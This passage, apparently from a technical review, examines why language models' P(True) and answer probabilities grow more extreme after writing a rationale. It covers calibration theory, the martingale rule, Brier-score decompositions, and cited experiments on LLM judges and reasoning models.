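That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because some ordering remained in Qwen3 4B's trivia scores. The paper's method may explain some of the disagreement. It measures the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting every non-empty bin equally. With bins of equal width, the top six groups in the table above would all fall into one bin, hiding the difference between 45% and 94%. The few answers in the middle bins would then strongly influence the result.

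The answers were also much longer than short trivia answers, and most of their text was reasoning. Average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. P(True) may be worse at judging long solutions, but those results do not show how the same models would have judged the final answers without the reasoning.

### Where P(True) does poorly

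P(True) sometimes fails at ranking too. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested three models on questions about tables and found AUROC values between 0.51 and 0.61, little better than chance. For Google's Gemini, P(True) scored 0.507, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence. P(True) may score low because checking an answer about a table can require finding the right cells and redoing a calculation, which is a lot to do in the single step before a verdict. But that would not explain why stated confidence did so much better.

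Models may also agree too readily with whatever answer they see. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) calls this suggestibility bias and notes that it inflates P(True) whether or not the answer is correct. If the bias added the same amount to every logit gap, it would harm calibration without changing the ranking, but if it varied from question to question, it would harm the ranking too.

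In Phalod's results, P(True) separated correct answers from wrong ones much better on ARC-Challenge science questions than on TruthfulQA. Qwen-7B's error rate on ARC-Challenge fell from about 40% to 12% when Phalod kept only the half of its answers with the highest P(True). On TruthfulQA, the same procedure reduced the error rate only from 47% to 35%. In some settings, P(True) ranked answers better than answer-token probability did but had a worse ECE or Brier score.

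The one reasoning model in that study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.463 on ARC-Challenge and 0.494 on TruthfulQA under the default prompt. Phalod does not establish why. The model may have performed badly because it had learned to reason before answering but had to give a verdict immediately.

Even where P(True) ranks answers well, it may leave out some of what the model has computed. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on the internal activity of three open models at the moment of the verdict. If a person could review only 5% of the solutions, the classifier would catch between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the verdict probability in all six experiments. But it needed labelled answers from the same task, and its AUROC fell on a different set of problems.

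### The right baseline for measuring the effect of a rationale

A fair test of how a rationale affects a current model compares that model's P(True) with and without the rationale, using the same proposed answers and verdict prompt. The answers need to stay fixed because reasoning can also change which answer a model proposes. If they contain working, it should be present in both conditions or in neither. If the baseline were instead the well-calibrated model of 2022, extreme values that later training had already produced would be wrongly attributed to the rationale.

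Both readings should also use the same normalisation. A rationale could make the model more likely to answer in the expected format, which would raise the raw probability of "True" even if its ratio to the probability of "False" stayed the same. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) found that normalised P(True) did better than raw P(True) in all eight languages it tested.

Published P(True) figures for reasoning models need some care, because some are measured after a rationale. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, notes that the first token of a reply may be formatting or the start of a reasoning section. One of its methods therefore searches backwards from the end of the reply for "true" or "false" and takes the probability at that position, which in a reasoning model comes after the rationale.

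When P(True) is already extreme, a large change in the logit gap can look small as a change in probability. If a rationale moves P(True) from 0.999 to 0.99999, the probability rises by less than 0.001, but the logit gap grows from 6.9 to 11.5. A good comparison would therefore include logit gaps, calibration, ranking, and the share of values that were already near 0 or 1 before the model wrote a rationale.

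## How much more extreme does the verdict become after a rationale?

In most published comparisons, a model's probabilities move closer to 0 or 1 after it writes a rationale. The size of the change varies widely between models, partly because some are almost certain before they start reasoning. Most of these studies measure the probability of a multiple-choice answer, a preference between two texts, or a score, and few measure P(True) itself.

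### An early case in training labels

Bai and colleagues (2022) observed this effect in *Constitutional AI* while training Anthropic's assistant to avoid harmful replies without asking people to label the harmful ones. A language model, called the feedback model, did the labelling instead. It received a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing between them, such as picking the less harmful one. The researchers normalised the probabilities of (A) and (B) and used them as targets for training a second model, whose scores then guided the assistant's reinforcement learning.

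When the feedback model answered immediately, training on its probabilities gave much better results than rounding every label to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspected that this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When they asked the model to think step by step first, it usually named the better reply explicitly in its rationale, and its probabilities were then "nearly 0 or 1" and poorly calibrated. Assistants trained with these labels gave more extreme responses.

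The researchers responded by clamping the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to its nearest end. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results. Clamping to that range cuts the logit gap of a 0.999 label from 6.9 to 0.4. Since nearly all the labels were outside the range, clamping kept the direction of each preference but discarded its strength. The improvement in training suggests that the strengths contained little useful information.

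Bai and colleagues give no distribution of the probabilities, and they describe the benefit of clamping as a qualitative impression. They also used a model trained only to predict text for the immediate labels, but one trained with human feedback for the rationales, because it reasoned better. Kadavath and colleagues found that training with human feedback exaggerates probabilities even without reasoning, so the rationale may not account for the whole difference.

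### Multiple-choice exams

Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same models with and without reasoning. They gave more than 15,000 exam questions from the MMLU collection to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning first. Both prompts included the same solved example. They then recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose.

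The average probability rose in all seven models. Greater accuracy could explain some of this rise, since reasoning also made the models more accurate, and models tend to give higher probabilities to correct answers. Fu and colleagues therefore looked at right and wrong answers separately. The probability rose for both, but more for wrong answers. They plot the increases in bar charts without listing the values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its exact size.

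Probabilities rise more for wrong answers partly because correct answers tend to start higher and can't go above 1. If reasoning raises the average for correct answers from 0.95 to 0.995 and the average for wrong answers from 0.70 to 0.90, the wrong answers gain 0.20 and the correct ones only 0.045. But the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal the logit gap when there are two options, rise by 2.35 for the correct answers and 1.35 for the wrong ones, so the correct answers move further on that scale. The bar charts therefore don't establish that reasoning has a stronger effect on wrong answers.

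The two groups of wrong answers also come from partly different questions, because reasoning corrects some mistakes and introduces others. The paper partly addresses this by looking at questions that a model got wrong under both prompts, where the probability of its chosen option still rose. It rose more on questions where reasoning had replaced a wrong answer with the right one, so the size of the increase seems to contain some information about correctness.

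The effect appeared in almost every subject. The largest increases in confidence were mostly in the sciences, and confidence tended to rise more in subjects where reasoning improved accuracy more. The clearest exceptions were history and moral disputes, where reasoning hardly improved accuracy and often reduced it, yet the probability the models assigned to wrong answers still rose considerably.

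### Judges of text quality

Developers often use one language model to judge another's replies, for example by scoring each reply or picking the better of two. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measures how a short explanation before the judgment changes the probabilities of the possible judgments. It has the clearest published figures on the size of the effect.

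They tested the judge on three tasks. In the first, it scores one reply at a time from 1 to 9. In the second, it sees two replies and scores both. In the third, it chooses the better of two replies. For each judgment, the researchers rescaled the options to run from 0 to 1 and computed the standard deviation of the judge's probability distribution over them. A standard deviation of 0 means that all the probability is on one option. The table gives the average standard deviations on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of replies in which one reply is known to be better.

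| Judge and task | Spread without reasoning | Spread after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one reply | 0.103 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o, scoring two replies | 0.066 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one reply | 0.101 | 0.060 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring two replies | 0.106 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two | 0.318 | 0.215 |

The spread also shrank in all six cases on MT-Bench, a second set of replies with human preferences.

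One point on the nine-point scale equals 0.125 after rescaling, so the spread of GPT-4o's score distribution for a single reply fell from about 0.8 of a point to 0.3. A narrower distribution isn't quite the same as a more extreme one, since a judge can put nearly all its probability on a 5, the middle of the scale.

The choice between two replies is closer to P(True), because there are only two possible verdicts. If one option has probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). For a single verdict, Llama's figures correspond to a rise from about 0.89 to 0.95 in the probability of the preferred reply, and GPT-4o's to a rise from about 0.996 to 0.999996. But the published figures are averages over many pairs, and different mixtures of probabilities can produce the same average. GPT-4o's average standard deviation of 0.065 without reasoning could also mean that it gave each reply a probability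 of 0.5 in about 13% of the pairs and was certain about the rest. GPT-4o's choices already had little spread without reasoning, and the explanation removed most of what remained.

The lost spread matters if someone uses it, for example to break ties. Suppose a judge gives one reply a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the mean scores are 7.4 and 7.1, so the mean ranks the first reply higher. If reasoning moves nearly all the probability to 7 in both cases, the means will barely differ.

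The accuracy results fit this explanation. Across four judges scoring one reply at a time on RewardBench, leaving out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points when the researchers compared mean scores, but by only 1.4 points when they compared the most probable scores. The smaller judges benefited most. With mean scores, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 72.7% to 79.3%, and GPT-4o from 87.4% to 88.0%. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with reasoning (83.6%) than without it (83.2%).

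Reasoning helped more when small judges chose directly between two replies. The next table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, again using the probabilities and not just the written choice.

| Judge | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 48.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 88.6% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts is hard for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning can outweigh the harm from the narrower distribution. That seems plausible for Llama and Mistral. Prometheus is a less convincing example because it scored 33.4% on MT-Bench without reasoning, where guessing would give 50%, which suggests that something was wrong with its immediate verdicts. Part of its improvement to 75.4% with reasoning may be recovery from that failure.

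Reasoning can also improve a model's choices without improving its probabilities. On MT-Bench, reasoning increased the accuracy of GPT-4o's direct choices from 85.9% to 87.3%. But GPT-4o's mean squared error was always lowest without reasoning. This error is the same as the Brier score when all the human judges agree.

All the rationales in these experiments were brief, and Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per task. None of their four judges was a reasoning model.

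### Larger and newer models

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that answer-token probabilities were often heavily saturated after current reasoning models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had finished a long rationale. Because the probabilities had to vary from question to question for the study, Kumaran stopped the reasoning after 95% of its length for some question sets, asked for the model's current answer, and read the option probabilities at that point.

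This did not work on 500 questions from the hard tier of SuperGPQA, an expert-level exam covering subjects from engineering to law. Gemini 3 Flash had often not settled on an answer by the 95% point. Kumaran reports a saturation of about 9% at that point and 71% once the reasoning was complete. It is unclear exactly what these percentages mean. The paper defines saturation as the average probability of the most probable option, but with ten options at most, that average can't be below 10% if the probabilities add up to 1. The figures may instead be the share of questions with saturated probabilities, or the probabilities may not add up to 1.

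Whichever it is, most of the change happened in the last twentieth of the rationale. The probabilities also became slightly more informative as they became extreme, with AUROC rising from about 0.52, close to chance, to 0.58. This may be because the model had not yet worked out an answer when it gave the earlier probabilities. Both measurements came after a long stretch of reasoning, so they don't show how Gemini's immediate answers would have compared.

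The effect can also appear after a much shorter rationale. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) preregistered a comparison between the calibration of answer-token probabilities and that of stated confidence. Its prompts asked for some reasoning, in several cases limited to 100 words, followed by an answer and a confidence. After registering the plan, the researchers realised that the reasoning often contained a phrase such as "the answer should be: C", which heavily biased the probability of the letter that followed.

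They published the comparison anyway, for GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The answer-token probabilities tended to be higher than the confidence the same models stated, and were less well calibrated on most question sets. The experiment had no condition without reasoning, so it doesn't measure how much the rationale changed the probabilities, but it does show how easily a study can include the effect by accident.

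Classification tasks show similar saturation. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all the rationales sampled from a base model led to an overconfident probability for the final label.

### Confidence during the reasoning and in words

Two other papers from 2026 appear to support the same conclusion, but neither measures a verdict becoming more extreme.

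Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had Qwen2.5-7B solve 300 school mathematics problems and divided each solution into steps. Zhao calculated the confidence at each step from the average log-probability of its tokens and compared it with whether the final answer was correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, which Zhao describes as calibration worsening as the reasoning goes on.

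The arithmetic points to a simpler explanation. To get a number between 0 and 1, Zhao added 1.5 to the average log-probability, *m*, and applied the function

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + 1.5)))

A log-probability is never above 0, so this confidence cannot exceed 0.818. At the first step, it was between 0.802 and 0.818 for all 300 problems, and Zhao notes that the average stayed nearly constant afterwards. The ECE is therefore roughly 0.82 minus the share of correct answers. It was 0.186 at the first step because the model solved 63% of the problems. The ECE of 0.312 at the eighth step implies that the model solved about half of the problems whose solutions reached that step. Harder problems probably have longer solutions. Very few solutions reached the eighth step, and Zhao gives the number as 42 in one place and 25 in another.

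Zhao also tried a version of P(True), asking the model whether its own final answer was correct and reading the probability of "Yes". This probability was almost useless for ranking answers by correctness. Of the 221 answers with the highest values, 63.3% were correct, compared with 63.0% of all 300. Gulati and Wunder got a much better ranking from the same model, but their prompt included the full working. Zhao didn't test a second condition with a new rationale before the verdict, so the results can't show whether the working made the difference.

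Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, studied stated confidence. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, asked for four different amounts of reasoning, and then had the model write its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The paper argues that reasoning can make a model overconfident, but its own averages mostly point the other way:

| Reasoning requested | Correct | Average stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
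|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.954 | 0.493 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 0.981 | 0.249 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 0.989 | 0.336 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 0.984 | 0.245 |

Stated confidence rose by only about 0.03 because it was already near the top of the scale. Accuracy rose much more, so overconfidence fell by about half from the first row of the table to the last. The step-by-step condition was worse than the two-or-three-sentence one, which is the best support in the table for the paper's argument.

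The paper's main evidence is that expected calibration error (ECE) rises and then falls as the amount of reasoning increases, with values of 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015. These values can't be right under the standard definition. ECE averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy over bins, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap, which was 0.493 without reasoning.

Another problem is that only 574 of the 1,368 responses in the whole experiment were usable. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that an unsure model may be more likely to reply in a form they had to discard, which would inflate the average confidence. They also tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, but only without reasoning.

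### The measurements side by side

The spreads in this table are the RewardBench averages.

| Study | Quantity read | Models | Change after a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Probability of preferring reply A or B | Anthropic models, a different one in each condition | From fairly well calibrated to nearly 0 or 1 |
| Fu and colleagues | Probability of the chosen exam option | Seven, including GPT-4o | Higher for right and wrong answers, with a larger rise for wrong ones |
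| Wang and colleagues | Spread of a score from 1 to 9 | GPT-4o | 0.103 to 0.039 |
| Wang and colleagues | Spread of a choice between two replies | GPT-4o | 0.065 to 0.002 |
| Wang and colleagues | Spread of a choice between two replies | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.318 to 0.215 |
| Kumaran | Probabilities of exam options | Gemini 3 Flash | Saturation of 9% near the end of the reasoning, 71% at the end |
| *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* | Probability of the chosen option | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | No reading without a rationale; usually above stated confidence |
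| Zhao | Average token probability within each reasoning step | Qwen2.5-7B | Nearly constant, on a scale that stops at 0.818 |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Stated confidence | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of 0.954 to between 0.981 and 0.989 |

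## Would a perfectly calibrated model also become more extreme?

A perfectly calibrated model would usually become more extreme too. If reasoning reveals something about whether a claim is true, the model's probability should move towards 0 or 1, much as a weather forecaster becomes surer as the day approaches. The increases described in the previous section are therefore a fault only if claims with a given extreme readout turn out to be true more or less often than it indicates.

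### What new information does to a calibrated forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain each evening for the next day, and it rains on 70% of those days. In the morning, the forecaster looks at a radar image, which raises the forecast to 90% on three-quarters of the days and lowers it to 10% on the rest. The morning forecasts are more extreme, but they can also be perfectly calibrated. Their average is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%, the same as the evening forecast.

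The two have to match. If the forecaster could tell in the evening that the morning forecasts would average 0.8, the evening forecast should already have been 0.8. In symbols, the rule is

E[later belief | present belief = p] = p

where E stands for the average over everything the forecaster might learn. Statisticians call a sequence of beliefs with this property a martingale. The rule allows large changes, provided that the expected rises and falls cancel out.

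For a calibrated forecaster, large changes also mean better forecasts. The Brier score in this example is 0.21 in the evening and 0.09 in the morning. The improvement of 0.12 equals the average squared change in the forecast, 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6².

Confidence in wrong answers can rise even if a model is perfectly calibrated. Fu and colleagues found such a rise in all seven of their models. Suppose a calibrated model judges 100 true-or-false claims and gives its preferred verdict a probability of 0.6 each time, so 40 verdicts are wrong. After reasoning, it changes some of its verdicts and gives each verdict a probability of 0.9, and 10 are wrong. The model is still calibrated, although its average confidence in wrong verdicts has risen from 0.6 to 0.9. More than about 10 errors would suggest that it is overconfident.

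A sound forecaster can also appear to break the rule if we look only at right answers or only at wrong ones. The morning forecasts above average 0.87 on the days when it rains and 0.30 on the dry days, even though the forecasts are unbiased. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for written solutions. Among solutions selected because they end correctly, the model's chance of reaching a correct answer rises on average from one token to the next. A test of the rule therefore has to include all the solutions.

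### The average over rationales

A model can write many different rationales for the same prompt. Let x be the prompt, including the proposed answer, r a rationale, and u(x, r) the readout after that rationale. The average readout, with each rationale weighted by the probability that the model writes it, is

p(x) = Σ P(r | x) × u(x, r)

where the sum runs over all possible rationales. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, use this notation for the probabilities of answer options, and it works equally well for a true-or-false verdict. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) draws a matching distinction between uncertainty about a question before the model has written any particular rationale and the uncertainty that remains after one.

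Nobody can add up all possible rationales, but the average of a few dozen sampled readouts gives an estimate of p(x).

The verdict-first P(True) need not equal p(x), the average of the rationale-first readings, even though probabilities normally add up in this way. The network computes each reading separately, from a different text, and nothing in that computation makes them add up. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses separate symbols for the two quantities for this reason, and *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction.

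A gap between the probabilities a model gives before and after reasoning can be a good sign. A model asked whether 17 × 24 is 408 might give "True" a probability of 0.7 immediately and 0.99 after almost any rationale, because it can do the multiplication step by step but not all at once. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would have given 0.99 immediately. For a reasoner with limits, the average probability across a group of claims can still stay the same after reasoning. Of all the claims that start at 0.7, about 70% should end up near 1 and the rest near 0.

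One way of measuring belief during reasoning satisfies the rule automatically. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) stop a rationale at several points, let the model finish it many times from each point, and count the final answers. Belief at each point is the average over all the ways the text could continue, including every possible next token. The expected belief after the next token must therefore equal the present belief, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Apart from sampling error, this measure can't fail the test, so the test is informative only if belief is measured another way.

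### The same readouts in two different worlds

Suppose a model writes one rationale for each of 1,000 claims, 700 of which are true. In 700 cases the rationale supports "true" and the readout is 0.99. In the other 300 it supports "false" and the readout is 0.01. The average readout is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, but the individual readouts could be excellent or terrible, depending on how many of the 700 claims rated 0.99 are actually true.

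In the first case, the model's rationale supports "true" for every true claim and "false" for every false one, and it would do the same if the model wrote another rationale. In the second case, 70% of the claims are still true, but each claim has a 70% chance of getting a rationale for "true" whether or not it is true.

| | Rationales track the truth | Rationales vary by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Readout 0.99, claim true | 700 | 490 |
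| Readout 0.99, claim false | 0 | 210 |
| Readout 0.01, claim true | 0 | 210 |
| Readout 0.01, claim false | 300 | 90 |
| Brier score, one readout per claim | 0.0001 | 0.412 |
| Brier score, average readout for each claim | 0.0001 | 0.210 |

In the first case, the readouts are off by 0.01, so they are nearly calibrated and, if anything, slightly underconfident. In the second, 70% of the claims with a readout of 0.99 are true, and so are 70% of the claims with a readout of 0.01. The model always gives its chosen verdict a probability of 0.99, but only 580 of its 1,000 verdicts are correct.

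A histogram of the 1,000 readouts would look identical in the two cases. Someone without an answer key could tell the cases apart by having the model write more rationales for each claim. Those rationales would all agree in the first case, while about three in ten would support the other verdict in the second.

The Brier score for single readouts in the second case comes from

0.58 × 0.01² + 0.42 × 0.99² = 0.412

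since 58% of the readouts miss the outcome by 0.01 and 42% miss it by 0.99. Replacing every readout with the claim's average, 0.696, gives

0.7 × 0.304² + 0.3 × 0.696² = 0.210

The difference is 0.202, which is also the variance of the readouts (their average squared distance from 0.696). The two possible readouts are 0.98 apart, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.98².

The match is no accident. Let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For any single claim,

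average of (u − y)² = (p − y)² + average of (u − p)²

where both averages are over rationales. To see why, write u − y as (u − p) + (p − y) and square it. This gives the two terms on the right and a cross term, 2(u − p)(p − y). The cross term averages to zero because u − p averages to zero by the definition of p, while p − y is the same for every rationale. A claim doesn't become true or false depending on which rationale the model happens to write.

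Gao and colleagues give the general version for any number of answer options and credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby's 1995 work on combining neural networks. Gao and colleagues' Brier score sums the squared errors for all the options, so with two verdicts every figure here would double.

The identity holds whether or not the readouts are calibrated, and it implies that the average readout never has a worse expected Brier score than a single readout. Averaging gives no improvement when all the rationales for a claim lead to the same readout, as in the first case, or when they all repeat the same mistake. When they repeat the same mistake, the whole error is in the first term on the right, (p − y)², which averaging does not reduce. Later remedies use this averaging and have the same limits.

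Variance in the readouts can therefore accompany either a better or a worse Brier score. The weather forecaster's morning forecasts moved in response to the weather, so their variance exactly equaled the improvement in the score. When readouts move because of a random choice between rationales, the variance makes the score worse.

### How one rationale hides the disagreement

In the second case, the model as a whole is quite uncertain about each claim, but a single run gives a readout of 0.99 or 0.01 with no sign of that uncertainty. This is because the model has already picked one line of argument, and the readout measures only the doubt that remains within that argument.

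It is possible to calculate how much is hidden. For a true-or-false verdict with probability p, a natural measure of uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. It splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of u(1 − u) + variance of u

In the example, the total uncertainty of 0.212 is the sum of 0.010 within rationales and 0.202 between them. A single readout can reflect only the part within rationales, which is about 5% of the total.

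Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, make this point about reasoning models in general. One completion shows a single path to an answer, but not how much support the answer would get in total from all the other paths the model could have taken.

After sampling several rationales, the researcher has to average the probability of the same verdict, "True", across all of them. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) point out in *The Cost of Reasoning*, a study of models that process images and text, that one common measure of uncertainty instead averages the log-probability of each sampled answer after its own rationale. In the example, the model's chosen verdict has a probability of 0.99 after every rationale, so this measure would indicate near-certainty even though three in ten verdicts disagree with the rest. Agreement, the share of rationales that end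 in the most common verdict, would be 70%, which also shows the split.

How far readouts disagree depends on the model and its training. Gao and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on a task in which 100 people had judged how one sentence relates to another. The average squared distance between a readout and the mean readout was 0.224 after they trained the model on the score of the averaged readout, and 0.003 after they trained it on the score of each readout separately. The example above would have a value of 0.403 on their scale.

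### Are changes in belief predictable?

An ideal reasoner's current belief doesn't predict whether its later belief will be higher or lower on average, so researchers can look for bias in a model's reasoning without knowing the right answers. Here, "belief" means only a probability that researchers obtain from the model's output.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models forecast events, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, read the reasoning and gave a belief between 0 and 1 for each step. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

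change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for an ideal reasoner. A positive score indicates what the paper calls entrenchment, in which beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low. With a score of 0.1, for example, the average change per step is 0.06 higher for a belief that starts at 0.8 than for one that starts at 0.2.

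When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and system prompt. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for contested opinions and 0.086 for paper decisions. The average for paper decisions seems to have been calculated without minus signs. All three negative scores were in that group, and counting them as negative lowers its average to 0.057. An instruction to think critically made little difference to the overall average, which was 0.072 with it and 0.075 without any system prompt.

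These slopes are modest, but they apply to each step and can add up over a long rationale. In forecasting, higher scores also went with worse predictions. Combinations with a score near 0 had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, the result of always answering 0.5, while those with a score around 0.04 had Brier scores above 0.25. He and colleagues did not find this relationship for paper acceptance decisions, which they suggest are too noisy to show it.

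You can't tell from a positive score which of the two beliefs is wrong. A model might describe its view cautiously in the first few sentences and plainly at the end, and the judge would then measure beliefs that move predictably away from the middle. The final belief could still be well calibrated. The forecasting results suggest that cautious openings aren't the full explanation, since they alone should not make the final predictions worse.

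Errors by the judge are a less likely explanation. If the judge rates one step too high, the starting belief looks too high and the next change too low, which lowers the score. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, confirmed this with a simulated reasoner that followed the rule exactly. With random errors added to its beliefs, its score was −0.035, and a correction based on the belief one step earlier brought it to 0.002. He and colleagues did not make this correction, so independent errors of this kind would have led them to underestimate entrenchment.

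Akke and colleagues applied the corrected score to five models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found the opposite bias. The models chose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. Their scores were negative, meaning that high beliefs tended to fall and low ones to rise, and beliefs moved more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. The first results changed beliefs about three times as much as later results did.

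Both findings can be right, because the models in the earlier study mostly elaborated on what was already in the prompt, while these models received new data at every step. Writing a rationale before a P(True) verdict is closer to what the models did in the earlier study, unless the model can search for information or run code.

Reasoning can also make a model's beliefs more accurate when it receives new evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared models' beliefs with the exact Bayesian probability, which correctly combines the evidence so far. In a game of twenty questions, turning on the models' reasoning modes made their updates much more accurate, and modern reasoning models came close to the exact probability however many questions had been asked. Some of the movement towards 0 or 1 in such a game is therefore correct.

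Two other studies use the probabilities of answer tokens, which are closer to P(True) than a judge's ratings are. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) recorded three small models' answer probabilities before reasoning and examined the rationales that followed. When Mistral-7B strongly preferred one answer before reasoning on a set of commonsense questions, its rationales tended to be shorter, to give fewer reasons against the other options, and to support the original answer more often.

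A calibrated model that starts at 0.95 would also rarely change its answer, only about one time in twenty if the reasoning settles the question. Wan and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, and the one-sided rationales are better evidence for it than the unchanged answers, because the study did not test whether the average probability after reasoning matched the average before. Mistral-7B's accuracy on these questions fell from 71.1% to 69.0%, so its rationales probably added little information.

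In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the averages, but without rationales. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, keeping its earlier answers in the text. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, which breaks the rule, and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the text started with five answers the model had given independently. So a model's own output can shift its probabilities predictably even when that output contains no argument.

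None of these studies applies the rule to P(True). To do so, researchers would group claims by their verdict-first P(True), have the model write rationales for each claim, and compare each group's average readout afterward with its starting value. Even then, a model can break the rule for a good reason. In tests by Xie and colleagues, for example, Qwen3 4B was almost certain of many wrong trivia answers before reasoning. Reasoning that corrected this would predictably lower the average for answers that started near 1, whereas a model that obeyed the rule would keep its original error.

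## What does the verdict token respond to after a rationale?

After a rationale, the verdict token's probability seems to depend mainly on the conclusion already in the text. Suppose a model checks whether 17 × 24 is 398, makes a mistake in the multiplication and writes "so the proposed answer is correct". The natural next word is "True", even though the product is 408. P(True) then measures how clearly the text implies a verdict rather than how likely that verdict is to be right. We call this the copying explanation.

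Extreme probabilities after a rationale would follow from training language models to predict text, because writers who have argued for a verdict nearly always go on to state it. Suppose that the writer states the expected verdict in 99 of every 100 such texts, but that verdict is right in only 80. A model that predicted these texts perfectly would give the expected verdict a probability of 0.99, a logit gap of 4.6. That probability would be well calibrated for the next word but overconfident as an estimate of whether the verdict is right, since a calibrated estimate would be 0.80, a logit gap of 1.4.

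Alternatively, the model may treat its rationale as evidence that could be wrong, and lower the probability accordingly. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two possibilities by changing the text before the token. Nearly all of these experiments measure answer-token probability, and only one includes a form of P(True).

### Sixty-four rationales for every question

Yaldiz and colleagues at Amazon published the copying explanation in January 2026, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on five-option commonsense questions and on labeling messages "Safe" or "Unsafe". For each item, they sampled 64 outputs and recorded the probability of the chosen letter or label. The table shows the share of these probabilities above 0.99, along with the results of a second experiment that replaced the rationale.

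| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense: readouts above 0.99 | 97.6% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Safety labels: readouts above 0.99 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Commonsense: answers changed by a replaced rationale | 92.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| Safety labels: answers changed by a replaced rationale | 100.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |

On separate test items from the same two sets, the models were right only 67% to 82% of the time, so many of their wrong answers must also have had a probability above 0.99. The sampling was random enough to include some unusual rationales, yet hardly any led to a moderate probability. Yaldiz and colleagues use this to explain why reinforcement learning doesn't correct the overconfidence, since it can only reward outputs the model already produces.

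A high P(True) after a rationale doesn't by itself show that the verdict token is copying the rationale's conclusion. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Qwen3 4B was already close to saturation on trivia before it had written any reasoning about the verdict. Testing the copying explanation requires changing the rationale while keeping the question the same.

### Reasoning borrowed from another question

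In the second experiment, Yaldiz and colleagues took cases in which a model had answered with a probability near 1 and replaced the rationale with one from a different item that had led to a different answer. For example, reasoning about a violent threat might follow a harmless message about gardening. The models switched to the inserted rationale's answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new answer's probability was again extremely close to 1.

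This is direct evidence that the text before the verdict token can determine both the answer and the confidence, even if that text is unrelated to the question. If the model had checked the rationale against the question, its confidence should have been lower at least some of the time.

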